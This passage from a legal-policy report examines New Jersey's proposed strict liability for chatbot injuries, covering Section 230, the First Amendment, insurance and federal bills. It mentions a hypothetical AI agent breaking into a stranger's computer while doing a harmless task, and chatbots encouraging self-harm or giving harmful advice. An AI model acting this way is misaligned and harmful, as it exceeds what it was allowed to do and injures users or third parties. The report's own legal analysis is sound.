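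Arbitration would not remove the provider's liability under Section 4, since an arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law. But arbitration is usually private and appeals are very limited, so a provider that arbitrated every claim could delay a public ruling on whether users must prove a defect.

Some people could avoid the clause. Minors can generally withdraw from contracts, and people who never used the chatbot have not agreed to anything. In the bank example, the woman accepted the bank's terms but not the developer's. *Hirsch v. Amper Financial Services* (2013) would help her, because the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company outside an arbitration agreement could not enforce it merely because the claims and the parties were closely connected. She might have to arbitrate against the bank while suing the developer in court.

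Terms of service can also specify that another state's law applies. A clause choosing California law could reduce a winning user's award, because California lowers awards when the user's own ordinary carelessness contributed to the harm. New Jersey courts usually enforce such clauses, but may refuse when the result would defeat an important New Jersey policy. The user would argue that Section 4 is such a policy.

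### Insurance

Businesses normally rely on general liability insurance when a customer is hurt, but these policies were not written with chatbots in mind and may now exclude them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, published optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One version applies to bodily injury claims, and another is for policies that cover products. Each insurer decides whether to add the clauses, so two banks with similar chatbots may have very different coverage.

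The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. In October it had reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Munich Re and a few specialist firms sell insurance for AI errors, but much of it pays for a business's own losses when a model performs badly and would not cover a claim for a customer's psychiatric injury.

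A business should read its insurance policy before relying on it, particularly if it runs a chatbot it did not build. Insurance would not cover punitive damages in any case, because New Jersey's courts do not let companies insure against them.

If A5607 passed, insurers might exclude chatbots more often or ask for evidence of testing before agreeing to cover them. Insurers need records of past claims to set a price, and very few cases about chatbot injuries have finished so far.

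### What businesses would probably do

**Testing and records.** More testing is the most likely change, but Section 4 would be only part of the reason, because another part of A5607 would require monthly risk assessments anyway. Plaintiffs already look for gaps in a company's safety work, according to Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), so providers have a reason to document that work now.

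A5607 would generally make providers delete chat logs after two years, which is also the usual time limit for injury claims in New Jersey. For children, the two years normally start at age 18. If a chatbot injured a 14-year-old, the provider might have to delete the log when he was 16, although he could sue until he was 20. The bill makes an exception for logs that other laws require a provider to keep, and a provider that expects a lawsuit must preserve its evidence. But many injured children would not have complained within two years, so both sides would lose the best record of what happened.

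There is some evidence that lawsuits lead chatbot companies to add protections for minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November, while it was defending *Garcia* and similar suits. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the suits may not have been the main cause.

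Other laws also press businesses to change their chatbots. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed S9051B, which restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), every user in the state gets the version for minors until they are proven to be an adult.

A5607 might make such a system awkward to run in New Jersey. It would stop providers from shaping a chatbot's answers with personal data other than what users type or upload, unless the user consents and the data is needed to meet the user's express request. A provider could break that rule by using the birth date on a teenager's account to make its chatbot's answers more cautious. Estimating age from the conversation would be safer, and so would refusing access altogether, because a refusal does not shape any answers.

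Businesses could also narrow what their chatbots do. A bank could limit a chatbot such as Penny to questions about balances and branch opening hours, and transfer every other question to an employee. Many businesses would find this cheap and sensible, but it would do more damage to a general chatbot, whose value lies in answering almost anything. A New York bill, S7263, would let people sue organisations whose chatbots give advice that only licensed professionals may give. *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, an article by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, urges operators to review their risks as such proposals spread, but nobody has yet measured how many features companies remove because of bills like these.

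Product liability has contributed to price increases and product withdrawals before. In the 1980s, several manufacturers stopped making the whooping cough vaccine as lawsuits multiplied, and its price rose steeply. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed liability costs, though demand had also collapsed. It resumed production after Congress limited lawsuits over older planes. Both cases involved national markets and large claims, so it is uncertain whether one state's law would have the same effect on chatbots.

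The most relevant example is the smaller company behind a therapy app called Ash, which blocked users in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy in August 2025. A company with one risky product can leave a state fairly cheaply. OpenAI or Google would lose millions of customers by leaving New Jersey, and could still face claims from residents who used their chatbots while travelling. Warnick writes that businesses have left Illinois partly because of its litigation climate, but he gives no figures and, as a defence lawyer, is not a neutral observer.

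Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, predicts the opposite. He expects companies to "build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions". This is plausible for safety features, because a better self-harm filter is useful everywhere. It is less plausible for liability, because a company can offer the same chatbot in every state and still owe damages under Section 4 only in cases that New Jersey law governs.

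### When and where the law would apply

The official statement on A5607 gives no effective date. A New Jersey statute takes effect on the July 4 after its passage unless it sets its own date. Legislators often choose a later date when businesses need time to prepare or an official has to write rules first.

Section 4 would probably not cover injuries that happened before it took effect. New Jersey courts presume that a new law applies only to later events, unless the legislature indicates otherwise or the law merely clarifies an older one. A user injured in 2026 might argue that the product declaration merely clarifies existing law. EPIC describes the liability rules in A5607 as a system that "clarifies" the status of chatbots. That argument would be much harder to make for the broad reading, since a right to recover without proving a defect would be new. If someone talked with a chatbot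 for months before and after the effective date, the court would have to decide when the injury happened, and perhaps how much of it came from the later conversations.

The bill's geographic reach is also uncertain, because the template's definition of a user does not require the person to live in New Jersey. Read literally, it would let a man in Texas sue a company in California under New Jersey law. Courts would reject that reading, because they presume that a state legislates for its own territory.

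In injury cases, New Jersey courts usually start with the law of the state where the injury happened, but apply another state's law if that state has a closer connection to the dispute. Section 4 would therefore clearly cover a Newark resident who used a chatbot at home and was hurt there. A woman who lives in Newark, works in Manhattan and talks with the chatbot in both places would have a harder case. Her home and treatment in New Jersey would favour New Jersey law, but the provider could point to the conversations in New York.

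New Jersey's courts also need authority over the company. This is easy to show for a provider that sells subscriptions in the state, but much harder for a foreign developer that only puts a model online. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey by a British-made machine could not sue the manufacturer in the state's courts, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not aimed its business at New Jersey. If a chatbot ran on such a foreign developer's model, an injured user might be able to sue only the local business that offered the chatbot.

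## Federal law that could block or narrow the claims

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so a chatbot provider could defeat a claim that is valid under New Jersey law. It would probably rely on the First Amendment or on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. The Trump administration also wants to override state AI laws, and Congress is considering AI bills, some of which include liability rules.

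### Section 230 and answers that a model writes

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Meta. The statute also bars inconsistent state-law claims, so New Jersey could not remove this protection by declaring chatbots to be products.

A chatbot provider that wanted this protection would need three premises:

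1. It runs an interactive computer service, a term that covers almost any website or app.

2. The user's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the harmful text.

3. The text is "information provided by another information content provider".

The third premise is doubtful. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". The provider's own model, not an outsider, generated the advice that the arthritis patient take methotrexate every day. According to the magazine Reason, Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect companies whose chatbots generate text. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, though a judge's remarks at argument are not binding.

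A provider would answer that a language model learns from text other people wrote and responds to prompts users write, so it rearranges other people's information, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a website. The provider could add that its model handles every prompt in the same way, and that courts have often protected such "neutral tools". But a search extract is a passage somebody else published, whereas a model can make a claim that appears nowhere in its training text. The user may not have supplied the claim either, as when a patient asks what dose to take.

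Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the provider's argument is stronger when the chatbot quotes what it finds. If a chatbot reproduces a paragraph from a foraging forum that calls a poisonous mushroom edible, and links to the forum, its provider looks much more like a search engine. But the provider is responsible for the omission if the chatbot summarises the paragraph and leaves out the forum's warning.

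Businesses that distribute someone else's chatbot have a stronger argument for protection. An app store could argue that the developer supplied both the app and its answers. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a ruling that dismissed claims against those three companies because one man had created all the harmful material. The claims included design defect and failure to warn, but the court did not treat those labels as decisive. A shop that embeds an unmodified chatbot in its website could make a similar argument. This would be harder for the bank whose chatbot invented a foreclosure, because the bank had connected the chatbot to the wrong customer's file and so helped to create the false answer.

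### What courts have held so far

No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, mainly because providers have not pressed that defense. Fortune (2025) reported that Character Technologies had not raised it in *Garcia*. Google did not raise Section 230 when it moved to dismiss a suit by Robert Starbuck, an activist whom its AI had allegedly accused of serious crimes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court considered only Google's three arguments about defamation law and let the case proceed.

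OpenAI also did not raise Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests this was tactical, since OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a bad precedent. OpenAI won the case in May 2025.

The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal court in California in March 2026. Investors had lost money in a stock fraud that scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. The scammers allegedly used a Meta tool that writes and illustrates variations on an advertiser's idea. When a Reuters journalist tested the tool with a question about making 10 percent a week, it added its own promises about "steady weekly income". Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*,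 quotes the court's conclusion that Meta had taken part by "literally generating" images and text. Section 230 did not protect Meta's role in generating this content, at least on the facts alleged.

A chatbot user would have an easier case than these investors, because the scammers supplied the basic lie and Meta's tool embellished it. However, *Bouck* is one trial judge's decision on unproven allegations.

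Federal courts in New Jersey must also follow *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit decided in 2024 after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, even though other people had made the videos. Under that reasoning, the text a company's chatbot writes is surely the company's own speech too. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that other courts disagree with *Anderson*, including a New York appeals court that treated recommendation algorithms as protected editorial work in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). New Jersey's state courts could follow either view until the U.S. Supreme Court settles the matter.

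### Social media cases about design

People who sue social media companies face a harder problem than people who sue chatbot companies, because users, not the companies, write the posts. Their lawyers therefore challenge the design of the platforms. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an early success, the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The plaintiffs sued Snap as the maker of the filter, not as the publisher of anyone's messages.

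The plaintiff who won a March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles used the same approach. Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, blamed features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit by the state and set a penalty of $375 million.

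Meta argued after the Los Angeles trial that Section 230 entitled it to win outright, because Kaley was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The argument has some force, since few people would keep scrolling without that content. The trial judge still refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta also plans to appeal in New Mexico.

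Other courts have mostly sided with plaintiffs on this question. In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a suit over Instagram's design (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). A New Mexico judge ruled in August that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms or features that keep people engaged.

The Ninth Circuit avoided the issue that month by holding that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, which let about 2,400 suits go ahead (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will now have to pay for long lawsuits before they can get weak claims dismissed. The decision also means that federal appeals courts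 in the western states may not rule on design claims until after trials. Kaley's case has already been tried in state court, so a state appeals court may reach the question first.

For chatbots, the distinction between design and content matters more under the First Amendment than under Section 230, because a company that writes the words itself may lose Section 230's protection but does not lose the First Amendment's for that reason.

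### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The First Amendment limits government action, including a court's order to pay damages. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to a private defamation suit. A provider would argue that its chatbot's answers are speech, that a claim over a harmful answer penalises the answer's meaning, and that most bad advice falls outside the recognised exceptions to First Amendment protection, such as incitement and fraud.

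Character Technologies tried a version of this argument in *Garcia*. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to her order as quoted by Courthouse News. It had compared its chatbots to other protected media without showing how they were similar. But Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press report that the Free Speech Center republished. The settlement left both points unresolved.

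Goldman finds the first point absurd, since stringing words together is speech, and thinks the judge should have asked who was speaking. The company had avoided that question by relying on its users' rights, perhaps because admitting that it speaks may make it easier to sue for defamation. FIRE, a free speech group, also told a court that Conway had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media.

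The best argument against First Amendment protection for a chatbot's output is that no person chose the words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court generally treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurrence that the answer might differ if a language model made the choices, because a human being might not have made an "inherently expressive" choice. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, relies on her opinion and on several law professors. It contrasts ordinary software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, with a language model, whose developer cannot predict what it will produce.

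Developers make human choices about expression when they write long policies on how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. The committee's analysis acknowledges that Volokh and colleagues think a model may convey its makers' ideas if a small group carefully shapes its output. Even if the company is not speaking, its users may still have a right to information. For example, a law that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would violate somebody's rights, regardless of who the speaker is.

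Courts will therefore probably give chatbot answers some protection. That protection should be weakest for answers the provider disowns. EPIC (2026) advised Maryland's legislators that the legally safest outputs for a state to regulate are those that "a chatbot operator will likely not claim as their own speech", such as encouragement to commit suicide. A provider whose policy forbids such encouragement could hardly argue that the student's chatbot was expressing the company's views.

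The two federal defences also conflict. To use Section 230, a provider has to say that the words came from someone else, but to claim First Amendment protection as a speaker, it has to say that they were its own. Lawyers can plead inconsistent arguments, but a judge may reject both. In August 2026, a federal judge in California held in *Meta v. Bonta* that personalised feeds were not the platforms' own speech because they reflect each user's interests. The platforms have appealed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that features which generate new material may lose both protections.

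### Harmful words and missing safeguards

If a chatbot's broken age check lets a 12-year-old open an account, a court can make the provider pay for the resulting injury without deciding what anyone may say. Requiring a time limit or a working parental control is similar, because neither depends on the subject of the conversation.

A claim that the chatbot said something harmful requires the court to judge its words. Courts have often rejected such claims about other media. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a young man who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The student's case is different because the chatbot was responding to one person who had told it that he was in danger, whereas a song is meant for a general audience.

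Cases about people who urge others to kill themselves are closer, and courts have divided on them. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) but upheld the ban on assisting it. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. But prosecutors had to prove that Carter acted at least recklessly, whereas Section 4 would apply even to a provider that was not careless.

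Liability without fault is the most vulnerable part of Section 4 when the injury comes from words. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault even for defamation. A provider will argue that it likewise should not be liable without fault for a chatbot's mistake about which mushrooms are safe to eat. An injured user could reply that *Gertz* concerned the press and damage to reputation, and that a state has a stronger interest in preventing poisoning and death.

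If a court extended *Gertz* to chatbots, users could still sue over harmful answers, but they would have to show negligence. In *Walters*, for example, the Georgia court relied partly on OpenAI's extensive work to reduce false answers as evidence that the company had not been negligent. Section 4 is meant to exclude that kind of defence.

The broad reading is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the narrow one. If a chatbot accurately tells a woman that her cancer is usually fatal and she becomes severely depressed, the broad reading would make the provider owe her damages because using the chatbot injured her. The First Amendment would almost certainly forbid that result. On the narrow reading, her claim would fail anyway because nothing was wrong with the chatbot. Courts prefer an interpretation that avoids a constitutional problem if the statute's wording allows one, so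 a provider could use the First Amendment to argue for the narrow reading without asking the judge to strike anything down.

EPIC's redraft of the Maryland bill may reflect the same caution. It keeps the template's rule about reasonable care but pairs it with actions for design, manufacturing and marketing defects. It also deletes a separate duty to ensure that a chatbot does not injure users. EPIC does not explain the edit in its letter. A5607 keeps such a duty.

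Design claims may also face First Amendment objections. Goldman regards an app's design as part of its developer's expression, and cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The court treated "addictive" as another word for "engaging." Goldman also argued in 2025 that the First Amendment forbids governments from requiring age checks online, and that an app therefore cannot be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court has since weakened that argument by upholding, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. The ruling would help a state defend age checks on sexual chatbots, but it is less clear whether it would cover age checks on a chatbot that helps with algebra.

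Many proposed safeguards also depend on content. A filter that interrupts conversations about self-harm has to identify the subject, and damages for omitting the filter pressure companies to change what their chatbots say. A plaintiff could reduce this difficulty by proposing a filter that blocks encouragement of self-harm but allows discussion of it.

A trade group's First Amendment challenge to Section 4 as a whole would probably fail. *Moody* requires a challenger to consider the full range of a law's applications, and some of Section 4's applications, such as a claim over a broken age check, look valid. Judges would more likely decide the First Amendment question one claim at a time.

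### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at replacing differing state AI laws with one national policy. The order cannot override state laws itself, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. Instead, it told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and the president's advisers to draft a bill that would override them. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

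In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, an argument that has little bearing on liability for injuries. Nobody can bring a similar challenge to Section 4 until New Jersey enacts it.

If the task force sued New Jersey, it would need a legal ground other than the order itself. The order suggests arguing that a state law conflicts with federal regulations or that it unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The first argument looks weak because no federal regulation sets a general safety standard for chatbots that Section 4 could conflict with.

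The order is aimed at state AI laws. The NJPLA is a general product liability law that covers products such as chargers and lawn mowers, so an ordinary negligence or product claim would be an odd target. Section 4 fits the order better because it applies only to chatbots. The order exempts child safety protections from the law it asks advisers to draft, but Section 4 protects users of every age.

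The White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which Congress has not enacted, makes a similar distinction. It would let states enforce generally applicable laws but stop them from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. If enacted, that rule could defeat a claim by the neighbour whom a deluded user attacked. It would not obviously affect a claim by the arthritis patient, whose injury involved no crime.

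### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would give injured people a federal claim based on defects. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a plaintiff alleging a design defect would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Courts could also infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, much as New Jersey courts can under *Myrlak*. The federal claim would therefore be close to the one that A5607 creates under the narrow reading of its Section 4.

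The federal bill would be less strict on deployers than Section 4. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system without the developer's permission or intentionally misused it. Otherwise it could ask to be dismissed from the case, provided that the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. The bank in the earlier example might avoid liability under the federal bill, because developers expect deployers to connect chatbots to their own records, but it would probably still be liable under Section 4.

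The federal claim would have some advantages for users. They would have four years to sue, and could sue over injuries that happened before the bill became law. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or limit where users can sue, which might let users avoid arbitration clauses. Barnes & Thornburg says that classifying AI systems as products would rule out arguments for immunity under Section 230. Congress, unlike New Jersey, can do that because it wrote Section 230.

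As introduced, the AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states protect users more strongly. It would therefore probably not displace Section 4 on either reading. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

More recent proposals focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a federal regulator, and none would override stronger state laws.

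Only the SAFE AI Act's liability rule deals with a subject close to that of Section 4. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clearest case would be an AI agent that broke into a stranger's computer while carrying out a harmless task. The rule would complement Section 4, which protects users, but it might not help the attacked neighbour, because her attacker was a man rather than a model.

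### Effects outside New Jersey

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade. A provider usually runs one model for the whole country, so it could argue that New Jersey would in effect regulate conversations in other states.

Section 4 does not discriminate against out-of-state companies, because it treats a company in San Francisco like one in Newark. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Ordinary product liability has that effect too, since a New Jersey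 verdict about a car may lead the manufacturer to redesign it for everyone.

The limits are clearer for individual cases. The Constitution bars a state from applying its own law to a dispute that has no significant connection to the state, so New Jersey could not cover the man in Texas even if its legislature clearly meant to. Under *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it also could not impose punitive damages on a company for conduct that was lawful where it occurred. Neither limit would help a provider much if a chatbot injured a New Jersey resident in New Jersey.

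### The most and least exposed claims

| Claim under Section 4 | Risk from Section 230 | Risk from the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A broken age check or parental control | Low | Low to moderate |
| One user's secrets shown to another | Low | Low |
| A wrong dose that the model generated | Low | Moderate, mainly because fault is not required |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Low | Moderate, and lower if the provider's policy forbids it |
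| Gloomy but lawful discussion of philosophy | Low | High |
| A false statement quoted from a website | High | High |
| Any claim against an app store over a developer's chatbot | High | Depends on the claim |

These ratings are estimates because appeals courts have decided almost none of these questions for chatbots. A federal law overriding state AI rules could defeat every claim in the table, but claims the NJPLA already allows might survive if Congress exempted generally applicable laws.

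The safest claims concern features that a jury can assess without judging an opinion. Users could bring most of these claims on the narrow reading, because a broken age check or a leaking memory feature is a defect. The First Amendment is most likely to block the claims that only the broad reading would allow, which concern answers from a chatbot that has no defect.

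## The arguments for and against strict liability for chatbots

Public debate about Section 4 has been brief. Most of the detailed testimony concerns similar bills elsewhere, particularly Illinois H.B. 5044, whose liability rule is almost identical, and two Maryland bills, HB 1250 and SB 827. The Maryland bills come from the same template but name the kinds of defect a user can sue over.

### Control over the design and the evidence

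Supporters of A5607 usually start from the fact that companies decide how their chatbots behave. Beverly Brown Ruggia of NJ Citizen Action, an advocacy group, told the New Jersey committee that "we can't rely on promises by tech CEOs", as Pizarro reported. In Maryland, EPIC (2026) testified that technology companies had shown they "cannot be trusted to self-regulate". Scholars add a point about evidence, and the full argument is:

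1. The provider decides how to train, test and monitor its chatbot.

2. The records of those decisions are inside the company.

3. A user who has to prove carelessness will therefore sometimes lose even though the company was careless.

4. So users should not have to prove carelessness.

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), courts adopted strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century because injured people had the same difficulty proving that manufacturers were negligent.

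A defender of the negligence standard can reply that a lawsuit gives the user access to the company's records. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that plaintiffs can use internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what a company knew. AI companies keep more of these records than most manufacturers do, and the user usually has the chat log. But the user gets the internal documents only after her case survives an early motion to dismiss, and she must then pay experts to interpret them. The reply is therefore fairly good when a death could bring millions of dollars in damages, but poor when the claim is for a $60,000 injury.

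The argument also gives no obvious reason to stop requiring proof of a defect. It is a reason to stop requiring proof of carelessness, but the narrow reading already does that. The supporters' own examples are all defective products. In *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America*, Winters (2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a dryer whose faulty heat sensor starts fires, and wants users to be able to sue a provider that "fails to embed simple and foreseeable safeguards". A chatbot without such safeguards would probably be defective under the NJPLA.

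### Spreading the cost of injuries

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the template, argues that product liability puts risks on "the parties best positioned to manage them", in the words of Parikh (2026), in *Written Testimony in Support of Senate Bill 827*. The idea has a long history. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court wrote that an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, whereas a manufacturer can insure against the risk and pass the cost on to the public. Applied to chatbots:

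1. A serious injury can ruin the person who suffers it.

2. The provider can insure against injuries or add their average cost to its price, so that every user pays a little.

3. The provider profits when people use its chatbot.

4. So the provider should pay for the injuries that its chatbot causes.

In the worked example with a million users, the cheaper safeguard still left injuries costing $8 per user a year. Without compensation, each of the four people hurt would lose $2 million.

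Lawsuits are an expensive way to insure people. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), estimate that for every dollar an injured person receives, the legal system uses up about one more. If that held for chatbots, users would pay about $16 a year for $8 of compensation. Health and disability insurance cost much less to run. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued in 1987 that insurance through product liability is unfair to poorer customers. A surgeon and a cashier pay the same price for a product, but an injured surgeon would receive much more for lost earnings.

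Many people have no disability insurance, though, and health insurance does not compensate a family for a death. Liability may also prevent some injuries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers have a reason to police more of a developer's conduct when the developer is liable for more harms.

This argument fits the broad reading better than the narrow one, because an injured person's bills are the same whether or not the chatbot was defective. But the same argument would apply to bicycles, and few people think a bicycle manufacturer should pay the bills of every rider who falls off.

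### Safety work that no court would require

The most developed scholarly case for strict liability comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In testimony to Rhode Island's legislature, Weil (2025) argued roughly as follows:

1. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to adopt a well-established safety practice that would have prevented the injury.

2. Leading experts think that making powerful future AI systems safe will take major technical breakthroughs, so established practices will not be enough.

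3. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods, including ones that no court would have required.

4. So developers should be strictly liable.

The third premise matches Shavell's point about research. Weil adds that product liability "tends to operate much like negligence in practice", so the argument supports the broad reading but offers little support for the narrow one.

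In the *Noema* essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. By February 2026, the proposal also included compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for risks too large to insure, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

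Section 4 would cover both a company training the most powerful models and a dentist whose chatbot books appointments, but the comparison with dynamite suits the company much better. A dentist who rents a model cannot research how to make it safe, so liability would only give her a reason to choose a safer supplier or drop the chatbot. Weil is also mainly concerned with catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction, whereas Section 4 protects users. Some other supporters of strict liability for AI want it only for particular dangers. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for certain weapons, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*.

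Scholars also disagree about how much tort law can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules for frontier AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. Weil accepts that liability has limits, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ends with what other policies would have to cover. A5607 would use both liability and regulation, since the Attorney General would also write safety rules.

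### Answers that nobody can predict

On the other side, the fullest statement is NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026). It concerns the Illinois bill, not A5607, but its main argument would apply to Section 4 too:

1. What a chatbot produces depends on what the user types, and the same answer can help one person and harm another.

2. No provider can therefore predict every failure before release.

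3. A company should not be liable for harm that it could not foresee.

4. So strict liability is wrong for chatbots.

CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, made the same argument in Maryland, where it described "infinite variations of user input".

NetChoice contrasts chatbots with brake pads, electrical components and pharmaceuticals, whose dangers it calls predictable. Including pharmaceuticals weakens the contrast, because the same penicillin that cures one patient can kill another who is allergic to it, and product liability law has dealt with medicines for decades. A chatbot provider cannot predict which user will get a wrong answer about methotrexate, but it can foresee the risk by asking the question 10,000 times and measuring how often the answer is wrong. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) likewise treats fabricated legal citations as "a foreseeable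 engineering risk".

Parikh argues instead that Maryland's SB 827 would not make providers liable for every unexpected output, because it sets out claims for defects in design, manufacturing and marketing, which courts know how to limit. That argument applies to New Jersey's bill only on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, NetChoice is largely right, since a provider might have to pay for an error that no known method would have prevented. Even then, the proximate cause requirement would exclude some of the most surprising injuries.

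NetChoice would probably oppose Section 4 on either reading. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026), it objected to a clause that merely preserved product liability, arguing that the clause would expose companies to unlimited liability for behaviour no developer could foresee.

### Whether existing law is enough

NetChoice also told Illinois legislators that the state's negligence and fraud laws already protect users. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, added a point about incentives in BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026). Together they argue that:

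1. Existing law makes companies pay when they are careless or deceive people.

2. A company that has done neither has done nothing wrong.

3. Rules based on conduct encourage companies to behave responsibly, whereas strict liability looks only at outcomes.

4. So states should keep liability based on fault and fill any specific gaps.

BSA would accept a duty of care, especially one with a list of actions that satisfy it. CCIA prefers liability only for knowing or intentional conduct, which would protect companies more than existing law does. Under that standard, a provider that carelessly released an untested medical chatbot would not be liable to the users it harmed.

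Some scholars also prefer negligence. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), argues that it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems instead of treating the system as the wrongdoer. One difficulty with negligence is that courts usually judge carelessness partly by what others in the field do, and AI developers have few settled practices.

The third premise is the weakest. Careful companies injure fewer people, so they pay less under strict liability too. The industry also relies on existing law, which is odd because AI companies dispute what that law requires. OpenAI, for example, is arguing in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product. Winters wants legislation to settle the issue so that it is "not a litigation argument every time".

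NetChoice's argument also fits Illinois better than New Jersey. If New Jersey courts decided that chatbots are products, the NJPLA would absorb most negligence claims about their design and warnings, even without a new statute. Legislators who want negligence to govern chatbots would therefore probably have to pass a statute saying so.

### Small providers and useful answers

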